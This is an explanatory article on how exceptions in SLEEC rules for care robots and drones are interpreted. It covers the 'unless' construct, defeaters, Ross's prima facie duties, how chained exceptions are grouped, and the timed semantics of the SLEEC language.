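# Exceptions to Robot Rules: Defaults, Defeaters and the "Unless" Construct

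## What is an exception to a robot's rule?

Robots that work among people need rules about how to behave, and most such rules have exceptions. An exception is a circumstance in which the robot should not do what the rule ordinarily requires. Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022), in *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*, worked out an example that other researchers still use. It concerns a care robot and a pair of curtains:

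- When the user tells the robot to open the curtains, it should open them,
- UNLESS the user is "undressed", in which case it leaves them closed and tells the user that it cannot open them while the user is undressed,
- UNLESS the user is "highly distressed", in which case it opens them.

The first line respects the user's autonomy, since the robot does as the user asks. The second protects the user's privacy. The third is there because a refusal can do harm. A person who wants the curtains open and is politely refused may become very upset, and the authors consider that harm worse than the loss of privacy in this setting.

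Townsend and seven co-authors at the University of York call rules of this kind SLEEC rules, after the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms behind them. They had in mind a robot, then under development, that helps a person dress at home and also monitors the person's well-being. It has cameras to follow the user's posture and limbs, a voice interface, a smart watch that detects falls, and a link to the home automation system that lets it open and close curtains. A human carer closes the curtains with hardly a thought before helping someone undress, but a robot will do so only if somebody has written the rule. The "empathetic" in the name refers to the people who write the rules, since Townsend and colleagues do not expect the robot to feel anything.

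*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes SLEEC rules as governing how a system responds to particular conditions it meets while running, and leaves the system's overall objectives to other parts of the design. Researchers have since written such rules for other robots. In *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026) use a mobile robot with an arm, from a project named ALMI, which helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments to cook a pasta dish and calls for help after a fall or a fire. Casadei, De Sanctis and colleagues (2026) reuse the curtains example in *Leveraging Context-Oriented Programming to Implement Normative Rules in Autonomous Systems* to present a way of programming SLEEC rules into robots that run ROS, a common robot software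 framework. In their version, the robot also warns the distressed user when it opens the curtains.

### The parts of the rule

A norm is a rule about what an agent must do, must not do or may do. The curtain rule is a norm, and in a given situation it produces an obligation: the robot ought, now, to open these curtains. (The York authors also use "norm" more loosely, for values such as dignity.)

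In *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2023) separate what the robot ought to do from how it does it. The robot's sensors first establish that the user has asked it to open the curtains and is dressed. A reasoning program then applies the rule to these facts and concludes that the robot ought to open the curtains, and a planner works out how to open them. To write the rule for a machine, Troquard and colleagues sort its statements into three facts that the robot senses (the user has asked, is dressed, and is highly distressed) and three obligations (to open the curtains, not to open them, and to give the user the explanation). They also had to account for the word "tells", which the original rule uses for both the user's request and the robot's explanation.

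Their list has separate entries for a duty to open the curtains and a duty not to open them. A robot without the first duty may still open the curtains, unless it has the second. Much of what follows about exceptions depends on the difference between having no duty to open them and having a duty not to.

The first line of the curtain rule is a default rule, meaning it applies unless something in the situation overrides or cancels it. A condition that stops it from applying is a defeater. The first defeater here is that the user is undressed. Some authors call the whole "unless" clause a hedge or hedge clause.

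Engineers who want a computer to check such rules write them in the SLEEC language, a formal language that stays close to English. Calinescu and colleagues give this rule for the cooking robot:

`when MealTime then InformUser within 10 minutes unless userOccupied then RemindLater`

The language uses two kinds of input, events and measures. An event happens at a moment, such as when a timer signals the meal or a user asks for the curtains to be opened. A measure is a value that the robot can read when it needs it, such as whether the user is busy, dressed or distressed. Event names begin with a capital letter and measure names with a lowercase letter. A rule's trigger is the event that activates it, and the author may add a condition on the measures. The response is what the rule then requires or forbids. In the curtain rule, the trigger is the user's request, the response is opening the curtains,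 and both defeaters depend on measures.

### Undercutting and rebutting defeaters

Defeaters come in two kinds, rebutting and undercutting. The philosopher John Pollock introduced this distinction in the theory of knowledge in 1970 and 1974 to explain how new information can upset a well-founded belief. Pollock (2001), in *Defeasible Reasoning with Variable Degrees of Justification*, defines a rebutting defeater as a reason for denying the conclusion. If Jones says that it is raining, that is a reason to believe that it is, and Smith's report that it is not raining is a rebutting defeater. An undercutting defeater undermines the connection between the reason and the conclusion. If an object looks red and one then learns that a red lamp is shining on it, its appearance no longer supports the belief that it is red. But the lamp is not evidence that the object is some other colour, since red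 objects look red in red light too.

The same distinction applies to duties as well as beliefs. A rebutting defeater supports a contrary duty, while an undercutting defeater only cancels the existing duty. The user being undressed is a rebutting defeater. Privacy is a reason not to open the curtains, so the rule forbids the robot to open them.

A second curtain rule from Townsend and colleagues is an example of undercutting. The robot must close the curtains when dressing the user, unless it is on the third floor or above. The exception presumably exists because nobody can see in at that height. It removes the duty to close the curtains without creating a duty to leave them open, so the robot may do either.

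The first curtain rule can illustrate both kinds of exception. Townsend and colleagues mention one that they leave out of the finished rule: at night, with the lights off, the robot could open the curtains for an undressed user without exposing anyone. Darkness undercuts the privacy clause because it removes the reason for keeping the curtains closed, and the user's original request is then enough reason to open them. Distress rebuts the privacy clause because keeping the curtains closed is doing harm, which is itself a reason to open them. The robot needs evidence of what a passer-by could see to apply the first exception, and evidence of the user's state to apply the second.

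The SLEEC language allows both of Pollock's kinds of defeater but does not label them. In the account of Calinescu and colleagues, a rule does not apply when a defeater with no response of its own holds. If the rule's writer has attached a new response to the defeater, the robot must carry out that response instead. The new response need not be the opposite of the old one. For example, when the cooking robot finds the user busy at mealtime, it must put off the reminder. This replaces the duty to inform the user within ten minutes but does not ban the robot from mentioning dinner. Pollock's two kinds are therefore a little too coarse for the rules people write, but they do help a reader ask of any "unless" clause whether the robot is left with a contrary duty, some other duty or none.

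### Withdrawing a conclusion

Suppose the robot knows only that the user has asked it to open the curtains. Under the default rule, it should open them. Its camera then shows that the user is undressed, so the robot must withdraw that conclusion, although nothing it knew earlier has turned out to be false. If it next detects severe distress, it should again conclude that it should open the curtains.

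Ordinary deductive logic is monotonic, which means that learning more never removes a conclusion already drawn. In formal terms, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning*, if a set of premises entails a conclusion, so does every larger set that includes those premises. Reasoning with default rules is non-monotonic, because a new premise can force the reasoner to withdraw an earlier conclusion. Philosophers also call such reasoning defeasible, or open to defeat.

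Lawyers have long reasoned this way. According to the same encyclopedia entry, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart pointed out in 1949 that a claim can meet the standard definition of a contract and still fail because of exceptional circumstances. The judge has to decide from the incomplete facts that the two parties choose to present. Similarly, a robot in a bedroom has to act on incomplete information from its sensors. Computer scientists began to build formal systems for such reasoning around 1980. In one of them, Raymond Reiter's default logic, a default rule allows a conclusion as long as it is consistent with everything else the reasoner knows.

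A robot may not need a special logic to follow the curtain rule. Townsend and colleagues assume that it does, and present their rules as an application of non-monotonic reasoning. Troquard and colleagues translate the same rule into classical logic, which is monotonic, by making the user's state of dress part of the condition. Nothing follows from the request alone, so the robot has no early conclusion to take back, but it needs to know whether the user is dressed before it can conclude anything.

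### Prima facie duties

Ethics had a version of the default rule well before computer science did. The moral philosopher W. D. Ross (1877–1971) held that there are several basic kinds of duty, which can conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) describes his notion of prima facie duty as the most innovative element of his theory. In *What Makes Right Actions Right* (1930), Ross starts from relations between people, such as promiser and promisee, debtor and creditor, or friend and friend. Each relation gives rise to a prima facie duty, which Ross also calls a "conditional duty".

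The course notes *W. D. Ross's Moral Theory* quote Ross's definition of a prima facie duty. It is an act of a kind that would make it a "duty proper" if it were not also an act of another kind that changes the verdict. Opening the curtains closely fits this definition because it does what the user asked, and would be the robot's duty if it did not also expose an undressed person to the street.

When several prima facie duties apply at once, Ross says a person studies the situation until they form the considered opinion that one duty is more pressing than the others. That duty is then their actual duty in the case. Ross offers no formula for reaching this opinion, and he says "it is never more" than an opinion.

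Townsend and colleagues adopt Ross's seven principles (fidelity, reparation, gratitude, non-maleficence, benevolence, self-improvement and justice) and, like him, decline to give them a fixed ranking. The curtain rule shows why they had to add to his list. Of the values at stake in it, only non-maleficence, the duty not to do harm, is one of Ross's seven. Autonomy and privacy come from later bioethics and law.

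The larger departure from Ross is that the York robot's designers, together with users, carers, lawyers and others, weigh the duties in advance and write down the result, whereas Ross's agent weighs them itself on the spot. Townsend and colleagues chose this method because, they said, machines in 2022 had difficulty with moral dilemmas that depend heavily on context. People can inspect the robot's behaviour beforehand, but the robot has a considered answer only for situations that somebody thought of.

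### Inside the rule or above it

There are two ways to write an exception that keeps a robot from opening the curtains while the user is undressed. One is an "unless" clause, which puts the exception inside the rule it limits, as in "open the curtains when asked, unless the user is undressed". The other is to leave "open the curtains when asked" unchanged, add a second rule, "keep the curtains closed while the user is undressed", and set a priority, an ordering that determines which rule prevails when they conflict.

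The cooking robot of Calinescu and colleagues has both sorts of exception. If it finds the user on the floor, it must call emergency support within four minutes, unless the user is responsive and does not assent, in which case it must not call for one minute. That exception is inside the rule. A different rule requires the robot to call emergency support within two minutes of a smoke alarm. Suppose the user has fallen and refused help, and the smoke alarm goes off. The rule about falls does not mention smoke, but Calinescu and colleagues give the alarm higher priority, so it lifts the ban on calling. This exception is in the relation between the two rules, so someone who read only the rule about falls would miss it.

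An author who uses "unless" keeps everything about one request in one place, so a carer or a lawyer can read the rule and see what the robot will do. But the clause protects privacy only when the user asks the robot to open the curtains. If the robot also opens them every morning on a timer, the author has to repeat the exception in the timer rule. A separate privacy rule covers both cases, as well as any reason for opening the curtains that somebody adds later. However, someone has to decide how the privacy rule ranks against every rule it might conflict with.

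The two designs are not always interchangeable. The exception for an undressed user fits both designs, because a duty to keep the curtains closed can outrank a duty to open them. The third-floor exception is harder to write as a separate rule, because it cancels the duty to close the curtains without creating a duty to leave them open. An author who builds exceptions out of separate rules therefore also needs a kind of rule that can block another rule without requiring anything itself.

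## What does "unless" mean, and what happens when exceptions are stacked?

An author who puts exceptions inside a rule relies on the word "unless". People use it without trouble, but a computer needs an exact definition, and the most tempting one is wrong. Troquard and colleagues worked out a better definition before translating the curtain rule into logic. The ethicists, lawyers and other experts who write such rules must be able to trust that the translation preserves their meaning.

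### The exclusive-or mistake

Most listeners take "the robot opens the curtains unless the user is undressed" to mean that the robot opens the curtains if the user is dressed and does not open them if the user is undressed. On this reading, "A unless B" means "A if and only if not B". Logicians call this an exclusive or, because exactly one of A and B has to be true.

Troquard and colleagues argue that "A unless B" does not by itself mean that A is false when B is true. If Ana is in Florence unless she is in Rome, it seems to follow that she is in Florence if she is not in Rome. It also seems to follow that she is not in Florence if she is in Rome, but this depends on knowing that nobody can be in two cities at once. If Ana attends the meeting unless she is in Rome, it still follows that she attends if she is not in Rome. A listener will probably also assume that she stays away if she is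 in Rome, yet the speaker can add "but if she is in Rome she may still attend remotely" without contradiction.

The philosopher Paul Grice devised this test. He distinguished what a sentence means from what a listener infers from the speaker's choice to say it, and he called the inference a conversational implicature. If a speaker can cancel a suggestion without contradiction, it is not part of the sentence's meaning. The other half of the sentence about Ana fails the test, because a speaker who says that Ana attends unless she is in Rome cannot add, without contradiction, that Ana is not in Rome and may not attend.

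The same test applies to the curtain rule. After "the robot opens the curtains unless the user is undressed", a speaker can add, as the full rule does, that if the user is undressed, whether the robot opens them depends on how distressed the user is. If "unless the user is undressed" already ruled out any duty to open the curtains for an undressed user, the clause about distress would contradict it.

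The mistake can also make a robot's rules contradict each other. The dressing rule requires the robot to close the curtains when dressing the user, unless it is on the third floor or above. Suppose another rule requires it to close them whenever the user asks, and a user on the fifth floor asks while the robot is dressing them. On the exclusive-or reading, the dressing rule implies that the robot has no duty to close the curtains, which contradicts the second rule. Without that reading, the dressing rule has no consequence on the fifth floor, and the robot closes the curtains as asked.

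### Quine's reading, and "in which case"

The logician W. V. O. Quine held that "A unless B" means "if not B, then A", and Troquard and colleagues adopt this definition. Under it, A may be true or false when B is true. The definition omits the exclusive or's further claim that A is false when B is true, which fails Grice's test. An exception of this kind only cancels a duty, as an undercutting defeater does.

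Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, treat a bare "unless" in the same way. They built a tool that looks for faults in sets of SLEEC rules, and it begins by rewriting each rule without its exceptions. One of their examples is a curtain rule with a time limit:

`when OpenCurtainRequest then OpenCurtain within 30 minutes unless underDressed`

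The tool turns it into:

`when OpenCurtainRequest and not underDressed then OpenCurtain within 30 minutes`

The exception has become part of the condition, and the word "unless" is gone.

Quine reads "A unless B" as "if not B, then A", which is true whenever at least one of A and B is true. This makes "unless" the same as an ordinary "or". Since the order of the two parts of an "or" doesn't matter, "the robot opens the curtains unless the user is undressed" is logically equivalent to "the user is undressed unless the robot opens the curtains". Nobody would say the second sentence, because the robot's behaviour does not determine what the user is wearing. But both sentences are false only when the user is dressed and the robot does not open the curtains, and equivalence in classical logic depends only on when sentences are true or false.

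Troquard and colleagues think these oddities do no harm in practice, because authors of SLEEC rules normally attach a response to each exception. They define "A unless B in which case C" as two conditionals together:

- if not B, then A;
- if B, then C.

This is a stronger statement than "A unless B" because it also specifies what happens when the exception holds. It is also no longer symmetrical, so an author cannot swap A and B. An exception with no response of its own fits the same pattern if C is replaced with something that is always true, because the second conditional then requires nothing.

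The condition after "unless" can be as complicated as the author likes. In an example from Troquard and colleagues, a machine in a public office calls people by ticket number. It calls the next number unless the holder has agreed to give way to people with a certain disability and someone further back with that disability has asked for priority. In that case it calls the other person and thanks the one who gave way. This is still a single exception, and the difficulties begin when an author adds a second "unless".

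### From n exceptions to n + 1 conditionals

Troquard and colleagues write a SLEEC rule with n exceptions as "if C0 then O0", followed by a clause "unless Ck in which case Ok" for each k from 1 to n. C0 is the condition that triggers the rule, and O0 is the default response. Each Ck is an exception, and Ok is the response attached to it.

To translate a rule with two exceptions, they first add brackets, so that each exception belongs to the response just before it:

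if C0 then (O0 unless C1 in which case X)

Here X stands for the first exception's response together with the exception that qualifies it: "O1 unless C2 in which case O2".

The rest is substitution.

1. By the definition of "unless … in which case", X becomes "if not C2 then O1, and if C2 then O2".
2. By the same definition, the bracket becomes "if not C1 then O0, and if C1 then X", with the result of step 1 in place of X.
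3. C0 goes in front of everything, and each "if" inside an "if" merges with the one around it. "If p, then if q then r" means the same as "if p and q, then r".

What remains is three plain conditionals:

- if C0 holds and C1 does not, then O0;
- if C0 and C1 hold but C2 does not, then O1;
- if all three hold, then O2.

A third exception would qualify O2 by splitting the last line in two. If C3 is false, the response is still O2, and if C3 is true, it is O3. Each further exception adds one line, so n exceptions produce n + 1 conditionals. Whenever C0 holds, exactly one line applies, so the rule assigns the robot exactly one response.

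For the curtain rule, C0 is the user's request, C1 is that the user is not dressed, and C2 is that the user is highly distressed. The three conditionals are:

- if the user has asked and is dressed, the robot ought to open the curtains;
- if the user has asked, is undressed and is not highly distressed, it ought not to open them, and ought to explain why;
- if the user has asked, is undressed and is highly distressed, it ought to open them.

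Troquard and colleagues write this as (a ∧ ¬¬d → o) ∧ (a ∧ ¬d ∧ ¬h → n ∧ s) ∧ (a ∧ ¬d ∧ h → o). Here a means that the user has asked, d that the user is dressed, and h that the user is highly distressed. The duties are o, to open the curtains, n, not to open them, and s, to give the explanation. The first d has a double negation because the exception is "not dressed", and the first conditional applies when that exception is false.

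The translation is longer than the rule because it repeats conditions from line to line. The curtain rule mentions three conditions and its translation mentions eight. With n exceptions, the rule has n + 1 conditions and the translation has (n² + 5n + 2)/2, so a rule with ten exceptions has 11 conditions and its translation has 76. Troquard and colleagues describe this growth as quadratic. It is unlikely to cause problems in practice. Getir Yaman, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Specification, validation and verification of social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural requirements*, expect a robot to have tens of SLEEC rules rather than hundreds, and few rules with long lists of exceptions.

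### Two ways to bracket a chain

The derivation depends on where the brackets go, and the English sentence does not settle that. Troquard and colleagues nest to the right. The second exception qualifies the response to the first, so whether it holds makes no difference unless the first exception holds too. In a footnote, Troquard and colleagues mention that one could instead group to the left, so that each new "unless" applies to everything before it:

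if C0 then (Y unless C2 in which case O2)

Here Y stands for everything before the second exception: "O0 unless C1 in which case O1".

They say only that "a similar analysis can be done" for this version. The analysis is similar, but it produces a different rule.

Feng and colleagues group to the left. In an appendix they state that "A unless B unless C" is equivalent to "((A unless B) unless C)", and they define a function that removes the exceptions accordingly. It starts with the last exception and works inwards. Wherever it finds "R unless B then S", it keeps R for the situations in which B is false and S for those in which B is true. It then does the same with any exceptions left inside R. For a rule with two exceptions it produces:

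- if C0 and not C2 and not C1, then O0;
- if C0 and not C2 and C1, then O1;
- if C0 and C2, then O2.

The last line no longer mentions C1. When the last exception holds, its response applies whatever the earlier exceptions are.

Feng and colleagues also state that the size of the rewritten rule grows only in proportion to the size of the original. They seem to assume that the program stores each repeated condition once and refers back to it. Their version of a chain of n exceptions contains as many conditions as the right-nested one when written out in full.

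### The firefighting drone

A rule by Getir Yaman and colleagues brings out the difference. It is for a drone that looks for a fire at a warehouse, films the building for a human operator, and sprays water until the fire brigade arrives. The drone also carries a loud alarm. Their Rule4 covers the moment when the camera starts:

`when CameraStart then SoundAlarm unless personNearby then GoHome unless temperature > 35`

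The drone sounds its alarm when it starts filming. If somebody is nearby, it flies home instead, because a loud alarm close to a person, who is probably a firefighter, would be antisocial. The last exception has no response attached, so if it applies, the rule requires nothing.

Two yes-or-no conditions make four cases:

| Person nearby? | Temperature | Nested to the right | Grouped to the left |
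|---|---|---|---|
| No | 35 °C or below | Sound the alarm | Sound the alarm |
| Yes | 35 °C or below | Go home | Go home |
| Yes | Above 35 °C | Nothing required | Nothing required |
| No | Above 35 °C | Sound the alarm | Nothing required |

Suppose nobody is nearby and the air temperature is 40 degrees. If the chain nests to the right, the temperature matters only as an exception to flying home. The drone has no duty to fly home, so the exception has no effect and the alarm must sound. If the chain groups to the left, the temperature cancels the whole rule, including the duty to sound the alarm.

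Getir Yaman and colleagues also explain the rule in prose. They write that above 35 degrees "no response is required", and they add no condition about people, which points to the left-grouped reading. Their reason is that such heat suggests a fire, which outweighs the legal and ethical concerns about filming a bystander. That is a good reason to stay when a bystander is present, but both readings agree on that case. It does not explain why the drone should be excused from sounding its alarm when the site is empty.

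Their formal semantics leaves no doubt. They translate each rule into tock-CSP, a mathematical notation for processes that interact over time, in which a special event called "tock" marks the passing of one unit of time. For Rule4, the translation defines three small processes. One waits for the alarm to sound, another waits for the drone to go home, and the third ends immediately without requiring anything. The translated rule reads both measures at once and then chooses between the processes:

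- if the temperature is above 35, run the process that requires nothing;
- otherwise, if a person is nearby, run the process for going home;
- otherwise, run the process for the alarm.

The last exception is tested first, and the earlier one is tested only if the last is false. The general definition in the same section of the paper treats a list of any length this way, so stacked exceptions group to the left.

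Some authors may want the other grouping, and the SLEEC language lets them ask for it. Getir Yaman and colleagues allow curly brackets around a response and its exceptions to show what the exceptions apply to. An author who wants the temperature to count only against flying home can write:

`when CameraStart then SoundAlarm unless personNearby then {GoHome unless temperature > 35}`

### Why the curtain rule hides the difference

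With two exceptions, the readings can disagree only when the first exception is false and the second is true. The right-nested reading then requires the default response, O0, and the left-grouped reading requires the last one, O2. In the curtain rule, this combination occurs when the user is dressed but highly distressed. O0 and O2 are both "open the curtains", so the robot opens them under either reading, because the user is dressed under the right-nested one and because the user is distressed under the left-grouped one.

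This makes the field's favourite example a poor test of what a chain of exceptions means. The version by Casadei and colleagues makes it a better test with a small change: the robot also warns the distressed user when it opens the curtains, so the last response differs from the first. A dressed but distressed user would hear the warning if the chain groups to the left but not if it nests to the right.

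The two readings have more room to disagree in longer chains. They are sure to agree only when no exception holds, or when the exceptions that hold form an unbroken run from the start of the list, such as the first alone or the first two. For n exceptions, that is n + 1 cases out of 2ⁿ. The readings can differ in four cases out of eight with three exceptions, and in 26 out of 32 with five.

The two readings also differ when exceptions are listed without responses, which is perhaps where a beginner is most likely to go wrong. Suppose an author writes that the robot must close the curtains when dressing the user, unless the room is on the third floor or above, unless the window faces a blank wall. The author presumably means that either circumstance excuses the robot, and the left-grouped reading has that effect. In the right-nested reading, the blank wall has no effect because it could only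 be an exception to the response for high floors, and there is no such response. The robot would still have to close the curtains in a ground-floor room that faces a blank wall. An author can avoid the problem by joining the two circumstances with "or" in a single "unless" clause.

### Who uses which reading

The split is between research groups. Calinescu and colleagues (2026) state that when several exceptions hold, the robot must carry out the response of the "outermost" one. In a left-grouped chain, the outermost exception is the last, so their account agrees with those of Feng and colleagues and of Getir Yaman and colleagues. Radu Calinescu, Ana Cavalcanti and Beverley Townsend co-wrote all three papers.

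*Runtime Enforcement for Operationalizing Ethics in Autonomous Systems*, which shares two authors with the paper by Troquard and colleagues, follows their order of evaluation. It describes the last clause as "taking priority over the others", which could suggest the left-grouped reading. An example in the same paper shows that its authors mean the other one. A robot in a rehabilitation centre guides patients through their exercises, and one of its rules runs:

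- if the patient is not exercising, show the next exercise after one minute,
- UNLESS the patient did fewer repetitions than expected, in which case encourage the patient,
- UNLESS the patient has already been encouraged, in which case ask for the patient's input on a screen,
- UNLESS the exercises have caused physical problems, in which case tell the patient that the session is suspended and alert the nurse.

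The robot checks for physical problems only after it has encouraged the patient. This order is meant to keep its response proportionate and to avoid interrupting a session when the patient merely lacks motivation.

That choice has uncomfortable consequences. If a patient stops early because of a painful knee and has not yet been encouraged, the right-nested rule requires the robot to encourage the patient to finish. If the patient completes every repetition and then reports the pain, the robot waits a minute and shows the next exercise. A left-nested rule would require the robot to suspend the session and call the nurse in both cases. The paper acknowledges part of the problem and says that the robot's ordinary programming should deal with severe physical problems outside the SLEEC rules.

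Grouping the whole chain to the left would not suit this rule either, because a patient who has done every repetition but had some encouragement earlier would get a question on the screen instead of the next exercise. The clause about earlier encouragement makes sense only as an exception to giving encouragement, while the clause about physical problems makes more sense as an exception to everything. No single convention handles both, so the rule's author needs brackets.

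When a tool has no brackets, an author can write the conditions so that both readings give the same result. If the temperature in Rule4 should matter only when a person is nearby, the last exception can be "unless personNearby and temperature > 35". If it should cancel the whole rule, the author can leave the original last exception unchanged and widen the one before it to "unless personNearby or temperature > 35 then GoHome". Above 35 degrees, both exceptions then hold, and the last one applies under either bracketing. The rule is clumsier to read, but it keeps its meaning when someone moves it between research groups' software.

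### Should rules use "unless" at all?

One response is to replace "unless" with "if … then … else", as *Fuzzy Representation of Norms* (Assadi and Inverardi, 2026) does to avoid ambiguity. Inverardi also co-wrote the paper by Troquard and colleagues, so the change partly reflects second thoughts within the same group. The new version of the curtain rule reads: if the user is dressed, open the curtains; else, if the user is not highly distressed, do not open them; else, open them. The paper then turns to its main subject, how to give conditions such as "highly distressed" a degree.

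Getir Yaman and colleagues considered "if … then … else" but rejected it. They designed the SLEEC language with lawyers, ethicists, sociologists and psychologists, and they report that these collaborators "strongly preferred" the "unless" form, mainly because it made rules with several exceptions easier to read. But people can misunderstand a rule they find easy to read, and two groups of specialists have interpreted rules of this kind differently.

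Assadi and Inverardi also object that treating "unless" as a logical connective leads to inconsistencies, because "p or q or r" is not equivalent to "(p or q) and (p or r)". They are right that the two formulas differ. Let p be that the robot closes the curtains, q that the room is on a high floor, and r that the window faces a blank wall. "p or q or r" is then Quine's reading of one rule with two exceptions, and either exception is enough to excuse the robot. The other formula corresponds to two separate rules, "close the curtains unless the floor is high" and "close the curtains unless the window faces a wall". A robot that must obey both is excused only when both exceptions hold. In a fifth-floor room that overlooks the street, the single rule lets the robot leave the curtains open, while the pair of rules requires it to close them.

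However, the objection does not apply to the right-nested translation. Once C0 holds, the first conditional in that translation amounts to "O0 or C1", which has the form "p or q". The second exception, C2, appears only in conditionals that already assume C1, so the translation never produces "O0 or C2" and does not require the two formulas to be equivalent. In the curtain rule, "O0 or C2" would mean that the robot ought to open the curtains for every user who is not highly distressed, including one who is undressed and calm, but the translation requires the opposite for that user. The translated rule is also consistent, provided that none of its responses is self-contradictory, because no two of its conditionals ever apply at once.

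The objection is a fair warning to people who write rules separately. If a lawyer and a carer each write the same default with a different exception, the combined rules are stricter than either intended.

The "if … then … else" version of the curtain rule matches the right-nested translation case by case, except that Assadi and Inverardi leave out the explanation to the user. It is also more compact. Each "else" applies only when the earlier tests have failed, so n exceptions need only n tests, and the quadratic growth disappears. But the conversion is easy to get wrong. Their general pattern turns "when c0 then a0 unless c1 in which case a1" into "if c0 then a0, else if c1 then a1". If c0 and c1 kept their original meanings, the robot would open the curtains on every request and consider the user's state of dress only when nobody had asked. The pattern works for the curtain rule because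 c0 now means "the user is dressed", which is the negation of the first exception, and c1 now means "the user is not highly distressed".

Their complaint about ambiguity is better founded than the logical objection, since the same chain of "unless" clauses has two meanings in the published work. An "else if" chain has only one. The tock-CSP version of Rule4 is itself such a chain and groups to the left, while the chain that Assadi and Inverardi wrote for the curtains nests to the right. Whoever rewrites a rule therefore still has to find out which meaning its author intended. For a rule like the drone's, the quickest way is to ask what should happen at 40 degrees with nobody around.

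## How do exceptions work when rules have deadlines?

If a robot has thirty minutes to open the curtains, the user may be dressed when the request comes but undressed before the time is up. Brackets determine which of two exceptions takes priority, but when the robot should check for them depends on how the SLEEC language treats time. The language's two formal definitions agree on this point but differ on some others.

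### Writing a timed rule

A specification in the SLEEC language has two blocks. The definitions block lists the events, measures and constants that the rules can use. Each measure is boolean (true or false), numeric, or a scale, which is an ordered list of words such as light, moderate and strong for the wind. A constant is a parameter whose name is in capitals. Its value can stay open until someone installs the robot and knows the building or the user's preferences. The rules block states the rules using these names.

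Events include more than physical movements. The definitions block in the Normative Requirements Repository's *ALMI (Ambient Assisted Living for Long-term Monitoring and Interaction)*, written for the cooking robot, contains `CallEmergencyServices`, `RemindLater`, `UseFirstPersonPluralLanguage` and `AgentHasAppropriateAppearance`.

Getir Yaman and colleagues published the full grammar. Slightly simplified, the part for rules is:

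```
rule       = name when trigger then response
trigger    = event [and condition]
response   = constraint defeater*
constraint = event
           | event within time [otherwise response]
           | not event within time
defeater   = unless condition [then response]
```

Square brackets mark optional parts, a vertical bar separates alternatives, and an asterisk means "zero or more". Authors can also put curly brackets around a response. A condition is built from measures, using comparisons and the words "and", "or" and "not".

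The grammar allows the condition after "unless" to mention measures but not events, so "unless the user is undressed" is possible, while "unless the user has rung the bell" needs a measure that records the ringing. A ban must have a time limit, because Getir Yaman and colleagues did not want a rule to disable an event permanently. Each constraint names a single event, so the original curtain rule, which requires the robot both to leave the curtains closed and to explain why, takes two rules in this language.

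Ribeiro, Calinescu and Cavalcanti (2026), in *The SLEEC Framework for Normative Requirements Engineering*, demonstrate the York group's tools on a robot that helps people dress. A small specification for such a robot could look like this:

```
def_start
  event OpenCurtainRequest
  event OpenCurtain
  event ExplainRefusal
  event DressingStarted
  event CloseCurtain
  measure underDressed: boolean
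  measure distress: scale(low, moderate, high)
  measure floor: numeric
def_end

rule_start
  Curtain1 when OpenCurtainRequest
           then OpenCurtain within 30 minutes
           unless underDressed then not OpenCurtain within 30 minutes
           unless distress = high then OpenCurtain within 1 minutes
  Curtain2 when OpenCurtainRequest and underDressed
           then ExplainRefusal within 1 minutes
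           unless distress = high
  Curtain3 when DressingStarted
           then CloseCurtain within 2 minutes
           unless floor >= 3
rule_end
```

In `Curtain1`, each "unless" has its own response. If the user is undressed, a thirty-minute ban on opening the curtains replaces the duty to open them, and if the user is highly distressed, the robot must open them within one minute. The last two rules each have an "unless" with no response, so when the exception applies, the robot has no duty under that rule. York's stacked exceptions group to the left, so the robot must open the curtains within a minute for a highly distressed user, whether dressed or not.

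### Counting ticks

Getir Yaman and colleagues define the meaning of each rule as a tock-CSP process, in which time passes in ticks. In their tool a tick is one second, so thirty minutes is 1,800 ticks. They chose tock-CSP over first-order logic or temporal logic because they wanted one notation for comparing rules with each other and checking a robot's design against them.

Take the thirty-minute curtain rule from Feng and colleagues, whose only exception is `underDressed`. With the names shortened, the York definition turns it into:

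```
Rule       = Trigger ; Monitoring ; Rule
Trigger    = OpenCurtainRequest → Skip  □  OpenCurtain → Trigger
Monitoring = 0 ◀ (underDressed?v →
                  if v then Skip
                  else 1800 ◀ (OpenCurtain → Skip))
```

The semicolon means "followed by", the arrow means "and then", the square means "or", and `Skip` means "finished". A number before the black triangle is the maximum number of ticks that may pass before the next event.

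1. It waits for a request. In the meantime the robot may open the curtains as often as it likes, because the rule imposes nothing until somebody asks.
2. When the request comes, it reads `underDressed`. The limit on this reading is 0 ticks, so no time passes between the request and the reading.
3. If the user is undressed, the process has nothing to monitor. If the user is dressed, `OpenCurtain` must happen before more than 1,800 ticks have gone by.
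4. Once the curtains are open, or straight away if there was nothing to monitor, the process starts again and waits for the next request.

If a rule has several exceptions, then in step 2 the process reads every measure the exceptions mention, one after another and each with a limit of 0. It then selects one response to monitor. This assumes that the robot can get the value of a measure instantly at any time, which Getir Yaman and colleagues include in their definition of a measure.

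A ban is simpler. For `not OpenCurtain within 30 minutes`, the process waits for 1,800 ticks and offers no other event during that time, so opening the curtains would break the rule.

### Judging a finished record

Feng and colleagues start from a record of what happened, which they call a trace. A trace is a finite sequence of states, each containing the set of events that occurred at that moment, the value of every measure, and the time. Times must increase from one state to the next, but they can jump, so a trace might go from minute 0 straight to minute 5.

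Feng and colleagues give separate definitions of when a robot meets a duty and when it breaks one. Suppose the trigger occurs at time s and the limit is t.

- The robot meets a positive obligation, "e within t", if e occurs at some moment from s to s + t, both included. It breaks the obligation at s + t if e has not occurred by then.
- The robot meets a negative obligation, "not e within t", if e does not occur at any moment from s to s + t. It breaks the obligation the first time e occurs in that period.

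A robot with a duty to open the curtains by a deadline can meet it early, but breaks it only if the curtains are still closed at the deadline. The robot can break a ban early, but complies only by avoiding the banned action until the deadline.

A conditional obligation has the form "if p, then do this", and the robot meets it if p is false when the trigger occurs. A rule holds in a trace if the robot meets the obligation every time the trigger occurs.

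A trace that stops too soon can fail a rule even though the robot has done nothing wrong yet. Feng and colleagues give the example of a trace with only one state, in which a dressed user asks for the curtains to be opened. The trace does not fulfil the rule because the curtains never open in it. For such cases, they provide a second, "bounded" version of the definitions, which determines whether a violation has already happened by a given state.

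### When is the exception read?

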